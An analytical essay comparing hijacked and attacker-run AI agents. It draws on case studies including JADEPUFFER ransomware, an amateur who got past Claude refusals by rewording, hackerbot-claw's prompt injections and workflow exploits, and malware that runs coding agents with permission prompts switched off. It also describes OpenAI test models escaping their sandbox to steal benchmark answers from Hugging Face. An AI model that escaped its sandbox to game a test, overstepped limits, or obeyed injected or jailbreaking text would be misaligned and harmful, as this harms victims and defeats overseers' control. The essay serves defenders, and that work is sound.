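Outsiders can't check the estimate of Claude's share because Anthropic names none of the victims and only Anthropic and the attackers could see the full exchanges with Claude.

### JADEPUFFER: extortion with a lost key

On July 1, 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig reported an attack by an operator it calls JADEPUFFER. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, describes the attack as the first documented case of "agentic ransomware". In a ransomware attack, a criminal encrypts a victim's data and demands payment for the key.

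The attack began on a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The server was open to the internet and lacked the fix for a flaw that let anyone run code on it without logging in. More than a year earlier, the US government had listed the flaw as one that attackers were exploiting.

Once inside, the agent searched for passwords, cloud keys and keys to AI services, and copied Langflow's own database. It then looked for other systems it could reach from the server and tried default passwords on them. One password worked on a storage service. The agent also set the server to contact the attacker's machine every 30 minutes.

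The real target was a separate production server, which held a database and a service that stores settings for other programs. The agent connected to the database with a top-level administrator's credentials. Clark did not see the agent steal them and does not know where they came from.

The agent then tried to create its own administrator account in the settings service, but its first login failed. It tested two possible causes at once, identified the step that had produced a faulty password record, deleted the account and created it again. It issued this fix 31 seconds after the failed login, and the next attempt worked.

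Finally, the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted whole databases. According to a comment in its code, it had already backed up the data elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of this.

The victim could not have recovered the data by paying, because the agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is widely used as an example in technical documentation, but it also belongs to an active wallet, so Clark can't tell whether the model reproduced it from training data or the operator supplied it.

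### Who was in charge of JADEPUFFER?

Clark gives several reasons to think a model drove the attack. The agent ran more than 600 distinct pieces of code in a short time. Many contained plain-language comments explaining why it was taking a step, which people rarely write in code they will use once. When something failed, the agent quickly fixed the specific cause. It also acted on text planted on the server in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text.

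All of this is good evidence that a model chose and carried out the steps, but it doesn't show who picked the victim. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark says the attack was "driven end-to-end by the model's own decision-making", but that a human set up the operation, provided the servers behind it and chose the victim. CyberScoop adds that the unexplained database credentials indicate an earlier break-in by a person, which is plausible but goes further than Sysdig's report.

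In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), analyst Aaron Walton of Expel, another security company, complains that many secondhand accounts "lose sight of the operator". He thinks this operator was unskilled, because they didn't make sure the key was saved or supply their own Bitcoin address. The missing key is the better evidence, since it is uncertain who owns the address.

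Sysdig and Expel both accept that a person directed the operation and that the model did the technical work, so they disagree less than their headlines suggest. Judged by the three decisions above, the attack was AI-driven, because a human chose the target and the agent chose the steps. Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions, so nobody outside the operation knows who decided when it should stop.

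The operator's lack of skill also supports part of Sysdig's argument. If the person behind the attack couldn't manage an encryption key, the agent probably supplied most of the expertise. The victim still faced permanent loss of the data, rather than a ransom demand that might have recovered it if paid. ZeroFox likewise judged that agents' attack code was unreliable and likely to produce extortion demands that don't work.

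*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the attacker returned to the same Langflow server in July with purpose-built ransomware, which gave Sysdig reason to revise its picture of the operator. The new program targeted about 180 file types, including those that store trained AI models. It also corrected the earlier mistake by protecting its encryption keys in a standard way that would let the attacker unlock the files later.

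The agent's first attempt to download the program failed. In under five and a half minutes, it then wrote six scripts to break out of its isolated environment and reach the underlying machine, each fixing a problem in the previous one.

Sysdig's main evidence that this was the same operator is the contact address in the ransom note. Sysdig had already published that address, so an imitator could have copied it, but victims would then have written to someone else's mailbox. The attack also came from the same IP address as before.

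The better software makes "amateur" a less convincing description of the operator, who may have written it, bought it or had a model write it. Clark still says that in the first campaign a human could "point an agent at an environment", so the follow-up doesn't claim the agent had started choosing its own victims.

The Langflow server may have been a decoy. Clark mentions planted text and a "jail" that captured files, and the server was still vulnerable after Sysdig publicized the first attack. If it was a decoy, the second report is good evidence of what the attacker tried to do, but not evidence that any company lost its AI models.

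### The amateur who breached 14 companies

The third case shows most clearly what a human told an agent to do. Anthropic could see GTG-1002's prompts but did not publish the logs, and Sysdig saw only what JADEPUFFER's agent did to its targets. In June 2026 the malware research group OALABS described an attacker whose complete working folder it had obtained, including more than 1,000 agent sessions. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) brought the case to a wider audience in August.

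The attacker had installed his agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on someone else's server. Claude Code did most of the work. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the folder containing the agents and gave it to OALABS.

Even the Claude installation was stolen. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* traces it to a software developer who had used it to design websites. An attacker compromised the developer's server on February 2, 2026, and two weeks later copied the installation, including the developer's old sessions, to another machine.

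The attacker then gave Claude a target and a vague instruction, such as "recon this". According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the agent researched the target's exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them, checked that it had access and collected data. It also wrote a report on each successful break-in, with a dollar estimate of what the stolen data might be worth.

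The attacker claimed throughout that he was running an authorized security test. The two agents blocked his requests as policy violations only ten times in all those sessions, and he got around most of the blocks by rewording his requests. Most of the blocks came when he asked how to make money from stolen data, which is hard to explain as part of a test. He eventually got a list of options, including extortion and selling access.

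He breached at least 14 companies, but the logs contain no sign that he made any money. He was also careless about his identity. He asked Claude to edit his résumé, which included his full name and location, and later confirmed his home internet address.

The agent could make up for his lack of technical knowledge during a break-in, but it did not give him a criminal business or the skills to hide. OALABS also points out that the models were at least a generation behind the best available at the time. Their success is therefore a low estimate of what a similar attacker could do with a newer model.

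He breached more organizations than GTG-1002, but that doesn't show he outperformed it, because GTG-1002 targeted government agencies and major technology companies, which are generally harder to enter and more valuable to a spy.

### The rise in autumn 2026

Individual cases aren't enough to establish how common these attacks are, but government agencies began to report a broader change in late 2026. The change seems to have been recent, since Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on September 22 that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

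In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on November 24, Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's explanation that attackers were combining penetration-testing frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency named ARTEX as the most prominent framework and listed five others, including PentAGI.

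*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes incidents in which agents probed an organization's internet-facing systems in quick succession. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave attackers a foothold that an agent or a person could use later.

The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses or the tools, but attackers were finding old mistakes more quickly and cheaply. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It also considered the frameworks easy to detect but warned that future ones might be stealthier.

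The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on November 13 and a wider warning on December 5. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that campaigns since at least October had targeted critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. Earlier in the week of the December warning, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

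In *FBI Warns AI Agents Are Automating Attacks on US Government*, Faisal (2026) quotes the FBI's reference to "SI-driven, largely automated cyberattacks". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a presidential order requires federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term doesn't indicate how capable the attackers' models are. ThreatRoundup notes that humans still pick the targets and supervise the attacks, even in these "largely automated" cases.

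The British and American warnings both support the conclusion that these attacks are increasing. The rise is well supported, but its size is unknown because neither warning gives a count of incidents. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI published 102 internet addresses linked to the attacks, but one attacker can use many addresses and several attackers can share one. The agencies are also more likely to notice noisy frameworks than a careful attacker with custom software.

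### What the agent lacks and what it has instead

An attacker-run agent starts with no access to its target and often fails to get any. GTG-1002 used Claude against roughly 30 targets, and Claude failed to gain access to most of them.

An attacker's own agent also lacks the trusted status that makes a hijacked agent's actions look routine. An unknown machine that tries hundreds of requests against a login page rarely has an innocent reason. This is part of why defenders can detect the current frameworks fairly easily.

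An attacker's own agent also has to learn what the company has and where. A company's purchasing agent already has this information, such as which system pays the suppliers, but an outside agent must find it by probing and may get it wrong. Unfamiliar systems protect a company less than they used to, though, because models can quickly make sense of an unusual setup. Anthropic concludes that companies can no longer rely on obscurity for security.

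These disadvantages can disappear quickly once the agent obtains a credential. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. *AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own* (Alger, 2026) describes an intrusion in May 2026 that went from a vulnerable data-analysis tool to a stolen database in less than an hour.

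An attacker's own agent starts in a poor position, but it can see its errors and keep trying, as JADEPUFFER's did. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report had agents check whether security products recognized its malware, then modify and rebuild the malware until the products no longer recognized it.

An attacker's own agent can also work on many targets at once. A criminal group tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, with small changes for each. If each attempt costs almost nothing, the attack can be worthwhile even when few attempts succeed.

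The attacker chooses the agent's tools, too, and can add a password cracker or switch to another model when the first one refuses.

Most importantly, the victim has no authority over the agent and can't switch it off. The developer of a commercial model can ban an account or cancel a stolen key, but the attacker may have others, and an open-weight model running on the attacker's own machine has no account to ban. Removing a framework from the internet is also unreliable. ARTEX disappeared from GitHub on October 8, 2026, but ThreatRoundup cites a later count of 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after that date. Legitimate researchers ran some of the 8,427 panels.

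## Cases on the border between the two

Some recorded incidents combine the two threat models, and others fit neither. The four questions (who deployed the agent, whose authority it uses, who directs it, and what the defender can change) still help with these cases, although the answers for a single incident sometimes fit different threat models.

### hackerbot-claw: one campaign, both methods

In February 2026 an attacker's own agent tried to break into software projects and to hijack the projects' agents. It used a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, self-described as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, traces ten days of activity against at least seven projects, including ones from Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog.

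Outsiders propose changes to a GitHub project by opening a "pull request", and many projects check these requests with automated jobs called workflows. The agent scanned for workflows that held the project's credentials while running a stranger's code or treating a stranger's text as a command. These workflows contained no language model, but they were confused deputies much like Hardy's compiler.

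| Project | What the attacker tampered with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a popular list of software | A script that checks submissions | Code ran, and the agent took a token with write access |
| Akri | A script that updates version numbers | Code ran |
| Trivy, a security scanner | A setup step | Code ran, and the attacker took over the project |
| Datadog's code scanner | The name of a file | Code ran on the second attempt |
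| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | The name of a branch (a separate line of work) | Code probably ran |
| RustPython | The name of a branch | A first command ran, but an encoding error stopped the rest |
| ambient-code | The instructions for an AI code reviewer | The reviewer refused twice |

Sharma reports in one place that the agent's code ran in at least four of the seven projects, in another that it ran in at least six, and in the closing summary counts five as compromised. The evidence can support any of these figures, depending on how strictly one counts. Four cases are clear. Microsoft's would be a fifth, but the main sign is a delay of more than two and a half minutes in a step that should take milliseconds. RustPython would be a sixth if a partial success counts.

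The damage depended on which credentials the workflow could reach. Trivy's workflow had a token that worked across the whole organization of its maker, Aqua Security. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) describes how the attacker used it to make the project private, delete 97 releases and publish a tampered Trivy extension for code editors, all in under 45 minutes. According to a comment in the workflow, it never executed outsiders' code, but it did, because one of its steps was loaded from the outsider's copy of the project.

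Datadog had a similar flaw but suffered almost no harm. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) explains that the attacker added a harmless change on a new branch, but company-wide rules protected the main code and the releases, and the workflow exposed no critical secrets. Datadog's AI-based review system raised an alert 33 seconds after the first pull request opened. By then the attacker's command had already run and failed, so the restricted permissions limited the harm more than the quick detection did.

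### The attempts to hijack agents

The ambient-code project used Claude Code to review pull requests. The attacker replaced the project instructions file that Claude Code loads with instructions to alter the project and post a false approval. Claude Code recognized the attempt, refused and warned the maintainers. Twelve minutes later the attacker tried a subtler version, presented as project policy, and Claude Code refused again.

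The reviewer's tools only let it read the project and post comments so, as Sharma points out, it could not have changed any files even if the trick had worked. It could still have posted the false approval, and preventing that depended entirely on the model.

Datadog's own account describes two more hijacking attempts, which brings the campaign's total to four. The attacker filed two issues aimed at a Claude-based agent that sorts incoming reports for Datadog's main product. In one, the attacker told the agent to label every open issue, and in the other, to change the file that lists who is responsible for reviewing code. The agent refused both. Hamsen and colleagues published the contents of the issues, which are plainly prompt injections, although Cohen had taken them for decoys.

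The "autonomous" label needs the same care here as with GTG-1002 and JADEPUFFER. Cohen concludes that a human operator chose the targets and used a language model "as an execution layer". The agent pushed its first change 11 seconds after copying a project, which suggests heavy automation. But someone had started the account's own automation by hand ten times, in four working sessions, and soon after the Trivy break-in had reduced how often its public profile updated. This human involvement would make the campaign AI-driven rather than fully autonomous. The claim that the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 comes only from the attacker's profile.

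For most of the projects, hackerbot-claw was an attacker's own agent. It started with no authority, a stranger directed it, and the maintainers could change only their own workflows and tokens. The useful advice, to stop running strangers' code with valuable credentials, would have been the same if a person had typed every command. Only the owners of the two Claude-based agents also needed the hijacked-agent threat model.

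### Why this campaign can't rank the two methods

Attacks through ordinary flaws worked in most of the projects, while prompt injection failed in all four attempts, but this doesn't necessarily mean that ordinary flaws are more dangerous. Sharma calls Claude's detection "the only defense that held", although Datadog's branch protections held too.

Four failed attempts are weak evidence. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's published tests, in which an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p*, then 1 − (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.217, so *p* is about 0.24%, and an attacker with four attempts would succeed only about 1% of the time. For the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the reported chance of success was 58.4% with ten attempts. By the same arithmetic, four attempts would all fail about 70% of the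 time.

Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker can learn from each failure. The ambient-code reviewer also ran on a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The calculation shows only that four refusals would be expected from a strong model and unsurprising from a weak one.

The agent's choice of targets also skews the comparison in favor of workflow flaws. It searched for projects with a known flaw and then attacked those, which made a high success rate more likely. Nothing indicates that it had found the AI agents to be vulnerable before attacking them.

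The result also depends on whether successes are counted by project or by attempt. At awesome-go the attacker needed six pull requests over 18 hours, and the first four failed, so the attack succeeded on one project out of one but in two attempts out of six.

Hijacking had worked elsewhere, in Khan's tests of Cline's issue-handling agent. Unlike the reviewer at ambient-code, that agent could run commands. A ranking of the two threat models based on either case would mostly reflect how that project had set up its agent.

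### Malware that calls the victim's own agents

The tampered Trivy extension gave the attacker another way to use other people's agents. Each time a developer opened a project, the extension tried to start five coding agents, including Claude, Codex and Gemini, with their permission prompts switched off and their output hidden. According to Cohen, it gave them a prompt of about 2,000 words that presented the theft of keys and passwords as a legally required investigation. A later version told the agents to save their findings to a new repository in the developer's own GitHub account, where the upload would look like routine work.

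Cohen found no public repositories of that kind, so there is no confirmed theft. Perhaps nobody installed the later version, the agents refused, or the data left by another route.

Attackers had used the same idea six months earlier. In August 2025 someone published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building JavaScript software. The code looked for AI agents on the developer's machine and prompted them to search for files likely to contain secrets, such as cryptocurrency wallets. It uploaded stolen data to public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts.

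By the four questions, these were hijacked agents. The developer had installed the agent, and it ran with the developer's access, but the attacker directed it. The owner could also restrict or remove the agent.

However, the attack only partly fits the usual hijacking model. As in the Amazon Q case, the attacker was already running code on the machine and gave the agent its task directly, so a filter for incoming emails and web pages would have had nothing to check.

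The agent also gave the attacker less than in the mail assistant case, because malware running under a developer's account can usually read the developer's files by itself. The agent adds some judgment about which files are worth stealing, and its activity looks normal on a programmer's computer. So the hijacking model is right that everything the developer's agent can reach is at risk, but the first thing to fix is how the malicious package got onto the machine.

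### An agent's token and an agent's name

In some incidents an attacker takes something from a trusted agent without steering the agent. Salesloft's Drift is a chat agent that businesses put on their websites, and many had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, which store customer records. In August 2025 attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies.

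The trusted agent mattered here only because its tokens were valuable. The attackers used the companies' authority without needing to send the chat agent any messages, and the theft would have worked equally well with tokens from a product that contained no AI. Testing Drift thoroughly for prompt injection would not have made the companies any safer. The model of an outside intruder is more useful in this case because it focuses attention on which tokens exist, what they unlock and how quickly someone can cancel them.

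The attack on Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, used a trusted agent's name. On October 29, 2026, someone placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the Cursor marketplace. Cursor's *Security notice* describes an ordinary backdoor that collected details about the machine and tried to give the attacker access. The last step failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights. The notice mentions no attempt to steer Claude. The copies were available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users received one.

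Users who installed the extension thought they were getting a trusted agent, but they were harmed by conventional malware. Users relying on the hijacking model would worry about what Claude reads, when they needed to check where the software came from.

The earlier part of the attack did involve agents. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attacker first obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, an outside supplier of AI training and computing. The key gave access to stored records of coding-agent sessions, and a few of those records contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to reach some of Cursor's internal tools and eventually the marketplace.

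An agent's session records can therefore be nearly as sensitive as its credentials. They were still a target here long after the agents had finished their work, since most dated from 2025. Neither basic threat model draws much attention to them.

### Deceived models and unwelcome visitors

An attacker who runs a commercial model may also have to deceive it. GTG-1002's operators told Claude that it was doing defensive testing, and the amateur in the OALABS logs told his agents much the same. These attackers arguably hijacked Claude, since they got it to do work it would have refused if it had known the real purpose.

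For the victims, though, these were outside attacks by the attackers' own agents, and no victim could have filtered what Claude read or reduced its permissions. Anthropic, as the model's developer, faces a jailbreak in the same conversation, because the deception defeats its rules, and it can close the account.

In a December 2026 case, the service provider, Alibaba Cloud, was in the attacker's role. A developer in China was using an AI agent to run queries through Alibaba's official command-line tool when some of the answers came back as instructions to the agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the agent was told to provide the computer's login name, the project's address, and the agent's instructions and tools, among other things, none of which the queries needed.

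Alibaba confirmed that it had sent the prompts and said that frequent requests from an agent had triggered a measure against suspected abuse. It promised to stop returning such measures as prompts. Its explanation is incomplete, because the developer could later get the same response with a single request. The developer did not supply the information, and there is no sign that any agent did.

Alibaba was treating the visitor as a possible attacker's agent, while the developer had a trusted agent that an outsider was trying to redirect. Both descriptions are reasonable, so the right threat model depends on whose systems need protection. The developer needed the hijacking model. The case is a useful test of that model because the text came from a supplier with a genuine security certificate, which, as The Hacker News notes, shows where a response came from but doesn't make its instructions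 safe to follow.

Alibaba's method also works poorly against real attackers, because a criminal can prepare false answers. An honest developer's agent, however, could mistakenly reveal any secrets it holds.

### Intruders without an attacker

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes what looked like a typical attack. A malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines, and the intruder then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events and reported the incident to law enforcement. It did not know which model the "attacker" used, but thought it was either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one.

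Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had been the intruder. It had been measuring their hacking ability on a set of problems called ExploitGym, with some of their usual refusals reduced. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with packages and used it to get out. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, then broke in and took them.

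No outsider had directed the models, and OpenAI hadn't chosen Hugging Face as a target. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a security professor, who rejects the idea that the agent went rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." That is a fair description of the goal, which people at OpenAI had set, but it omits the choice of victim. In GTG-1002 and JADEPUFFER a person picked the targets, but here the models did, which brings this case closer to full autonomy than any of the criminal cases.

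OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had reached real organizations. In one case, Claude got into a production database, and in another it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. In the third, it scanned about 9,000 targets, according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026).

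Alspach writes that the models "managed to escape", which fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the connection open. The models therefore had no barrier to break, and they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. They got into those systems through weak passwords and services that required no login. Two of the three organizations affected hadn't noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

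The affected organizations had no reason to treat these agents differently from an attacker's, because the agents came from outside, had no permission to be there and used ordinary intrusion methods. The threat model for attackers' own agents was the right one for Hugging Face to use during the break-in, when it needed to close the hole, remove the intruder and replace the exposed credentials.

It was a worse guide to what would happen next. A criminal who has stolen data may sell it or demand a ransom, but these models were only trying to get test answers. A victim usually can't get an attacker to stop, but OpenAI could stop its own models, and it later deactivated the unreleased one. A company that finds an agent in its systems may therefore do well to contact the AI developers as well as the police.

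### Authority and direction

Much of the difficulty comes from treating two separate matters as one. The first is whose authority the agent uses, and the second is who directs it. In the simplest examples they go together, but they can vary independently:

| | An attacker directs the agent | No attacker directs the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent uses the victim's authority** | A hijacked agent, or an attacker's own agent with a stolen credential | A company's own agent that makes a harmful mistake |
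| **The agent has no authority from the victim** | An attacker's own agent before it gets in | A test agent that reaches an outside company |

An agent can move between the two threat models by gaining authority it did not start with. hackerbot-claw started with no authority at Aqua Security and had a powerful token minutes later. OpenAI's models likewise used stolen credentials at Hugging Face.

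Once an attacker's agent has a valid credential, it falls into the same category as a hijacked agent, and the two can look alike in a log. Who deployed the agent then matters again, because it determines how a company can respond. The company can switch off its own agent, although, as Cline found, a leaked credential stays valid until someone cancels it. Against an attacker's agent, the company can only cancel the credential and close the way in.

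Salesloft Drift can be classified by whose authority the attackers used, which was the victims', but not by the agent involved, because it doesn't matter whether they used one. The Cursor extension is similar, since the harmful part was a conventional program running with the user's permissions.

### Do chained attacks make the distinction useless?

Many serious attacks go through several stages, so a single incident can involve both threat models. A skeptic could argue that this makes the distinction pointless. The Trivy attack began with an attacker's own agent and ended with an attempt to hijack agents on developers' machines. The Cline attack probably began with a hijacked agent and led to a stolen token that someone used from outside.

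But a defender can apply the four questions to each step of an incident instead of classifying the whole incident. In the Trivy case, different organizations faced different steps. Aqua Security faced an outside agent that exploited a workflow, so limits on its own AI agents would not have helped. Developers who installed the extension had no control over Aqua's workflow. Their problem was a trusted agent on their own computers that could read their passwords and follow instructions from any program that started it.

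In both incidents a credential connected the stages, so limiting its access could have broken the chain. Without the organization-wide token, hackerbot-claw could still have run code in Trivy's workflow, but publishing an extension under Aqua's name would have been much harder. If Cline's nightly job had used keys that worked only for test versions, control of the issue-handling agent would not have led to a regular release.

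The skeptic is right about statistics, because the totals for each type of attack depend on whether we count Trivy as a hijacking, an attack by an outside agent, or both.

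## What research on human insiders adds

For more than twenty years, researchers who study insiders, meaning people with authorized access to an organization's systems, have dealt with the difficulty of telling a legitimate user from an attacker with a valid login. Much of their work applies to hijacked agents, but it applies to an attacker's own agent mainly after that agent has stolen someone's credentials.

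### Traitors, masqueraders and people who are tricked

In *A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research* (2008), Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo divide malicious insiders into traitors and masqueraders. A traitor is a legitimate user who turns their own access against the organization, while a masquerader steals a legitimate user's identity and acts under it. The traitor knows the systems well, and probably the security rules too, but the masquerader may know little about either. The researchers concede that the division is "not entirely satisfactory", because a disgruntled employee can also steal a coworker's password.

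CERT, a security division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, classifies insiders by intent. It defines a malicious insider, in wording reproduced by the training organization SANS, as a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who "intentionally exceeded or misused" authorized access and did harm. CERT separately defines an unintentional insider, in the institute's *Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014), as someone who "unwittingly causes harm" or makes serious harm much more likely. CERT added "unwittingly" to an earlier version of this definition to stress that these people mostly don't understand the effect of their actions.

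In 44 of the 110 unintentional cases CERT had collected, an outsider got in by deceiving an insider, for example with a fake email. The attacker then used malicious software in 23 of the 44 cases and the victim's login details in the others. CERT's collection included only publicly reported cases, and organizations are reluctant to report them, so the figures don't show how common such attacks are.

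The two schemes differ on who the insider is when a password is stolen. Ben Salem and colleagues count the thief, who now acts under a legitimate identity. CERT counts the employee who gave the password away, since the thief never had authorized access.

### Where each kind of agent fits

A hijacked agent most resembles CERT's unintentional insider, because an outsider tricks it into misusing its legitimate access. CERT's definition covers only people, but it is easily extended. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary from a British security think tank, replaces "person" with "entity".

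Official practice mostly does not yet treat AI systems as potential insiders. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that most US government definitions refer to a person or to personnel, so existing insider programs may not cover AI models. The insider guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency covers AI that deceives employees but not the risk from an organization's own AI systems, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*.

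When an outsider hijacks an agent, it is the outsider who intends the harm. The RUSI commentary instead gives AI systems subverted by criminals or hostile states as an example of AI causing harm intentionally, which would make a hijacked agent a kind of traitor. A company that treated the agent as disloyal might replace the model without stopping the next malicious email from reaching the new one.

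Comparing a hijacked agent to a traitor is more useful for detection than comparing it to a deceived employee. A deceived employee often makes one mistake, such as opening an attachment, and the outsider then carries out the attack with software or a stolen login. A hijacked agent may itself find the data, copy it, send it out and delete the originals, using its own credentials.

An attacker's own agent starts as an outsider. It becomes a masquerader when it uses a stolen credential, as hackerbot-claw did with Trivy's token. An agent that gets in through a software flaw and never uses anyone's identity fits neither category.

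*Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search Behavior Modeling Approach* assumes that a masquerader stays within the victim's existing access. Intruding agents often go further. The security company Elastic lists attempts to gain higher privileges and move between machines in the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test models. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* draws a lesson about insiders from the same incident, but the models were insiders only to OpenAI, which had given them their task and working environment.

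### Controls that carry over

*Separation of duties* divides a sensitive job among several people so that nobody can commit fraud alone. CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that requires two officials to sign a large cashier's check. It also describes an executive director whose changes to financial records nobody else had to verify. He wrote checks to himself, changed the payee names in the accounts and altered bank statements to match.

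A purchasing agent could do similar damage if it can both change a supplier's bank details and approve the payment. The company could split those jobs between two agents, or require a person to approve any payment to a new account.

Gardner and colleagues warn that people can easily get around separation of duties if only a written policy enforces it. This matters even more for an agent, because a line in its prompt telling it not to approve its own changes is only a policy, and a planted email can contradict it. The payment system itself has to block the agent from approving a change it made.

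Insider research also supports monitoring people after they log in. Ben Salem and colleagues complained that security work had focused on keeping outsiders out and paid far less attention to misuse by insiders. A company that doesn't monitor activity after login will miss a hijacked agent. The agent shouldn't be able to edit its own logs, for the same reason an employee shouldn't.

The practice of removing access promptly applies to agents almost unchanged. In one of CERT's cases, a company dismissed its director of information technology but left his administrator account active, and a month later he used it to delete about 1,000 files. In another, a systems administrator who had left six months earlier used an email account that still worked to tell 5,600 customers about a security flaw. The company closed soon afterward. Credentials can also keep working after an agent is removed, as Cline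 found after removing its own agent.

### Motive, deterrence and vetting

Much other advice about insiders is about why people do harm. The most common sources of stress in CERT's records were dismissal (375 incidents) and resignation (245). Warning behaviors included disgruntlement and suspicious foreign travel. A hijacked agent shows no such signs beforehand, because it may handle thousands of emails correctly and then misuse its access on the next one. RUSI's commentary notes that specialists struggle to find valid warning signs even in people, and that knowing what to look for in AI is harder still.

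Some warning signs may appear outside the agent, such as the suspicious test issues that preceded the unauthorized Cline release. A company that watches for strangers experimenting on its agent could learn of an attack before the agent does anything wrong.

Deterrence works poorly against hijacked agents because it relies on fear of getting caught and punished. An agent has no career to lose, and the outsider who wrote the planted text doesn't work for the company. Gardner and colleagues also recommend treating employees well, and a survey with 23 responses found less misbehavior in organizations that staff saw as supportive, but good management won't stop an agent from misreading an email.

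Vetting employees has a partial counterpart for AI models. Pistillo and colleagues propose adversarial tests in the settings where a model will work, followed by continuous monitoring of its reliability throughout its use. However, they are concerned with models that pursue unintended goals. A model could pass such a test and still obey a stranger's email, so a company worried about hijacking also has to test how easily outsiders can mislead its agent.

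### Copies, speed and resets

An employee who falls for a trick usually has colleagues who wouldn't, but copies of an agent with the same model, harness and tools share the same weakness. An attacker who finds wording that works on one copy can send it to all of them, though some may still ignore it. AI Now found that the same weakness can extend even to different models.

Separation of duties is weaker when both parties are agents. Gardner and colleagues argue that people are less likely to do harm if they have to involve a coworker. But an attacker doesn't have to recruit a second copy of a model, only show it the same text. A reviewer that sees a proposed payment and the list of approved suppliers, but not the email containing that text, would be harder to fool.

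An agent can also act faster than a human insider. CERT advises companies to review at least 30 days of a departing employee's activity, and 90 if they have the data. A mail assistant could forward every password-reset message in a mailbox before anyone opens the log. A later review would still help the company find out what it had lost, but only an automatic check before each action could prevent the loss.

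A company has much more control over an AI agent than over an employee. It can stop all its copies of the agent at once, read the record of what they did and start again from a clean version. Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind, which may be fair as a description of the damage but not of the company's ability to control it.

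### Where the evidence lies

Ben Salem and colleagues observe that behavior is hard to steal. Someone with a stolen credit card doesn't know what its owner usually buys, so unusual purchases give the thief away. Comparing users with their past habits therefore works well for finding masqueraders but poorly for finding traitors, who may behave normally.

Like a human thief, an attacker's agent with a stolen credential doesn't start out knowing the victim's habits, although it might learn them from old emails or session records. A hijacked agent is harder to detect by looking for unusual behavior, partly because its ordinary work varies a great deal from task to task.

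Better evidence comes from comparing what the user asked for, what the agent read and what it did. In the earlier example, the employee asked the mail assistant for a summary. After reading a stranger's email, the assistant began forwarding password-reset messages, which did not help produce the summary.

Ben Salem and colleagues describe ELICIT, a system that looked for employees who searched for, downloaded or printed documents they had no need to know about. It had to infer what each person's job required from their department, email contacts and shared projects. With an agent, the company usually has less to infer because the request is in writing.

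The comparison fails when the harmful action also serves the task. If planted text leads a purchasing agent to prefer one supplier, the agent may still place the kind of order the user requested.

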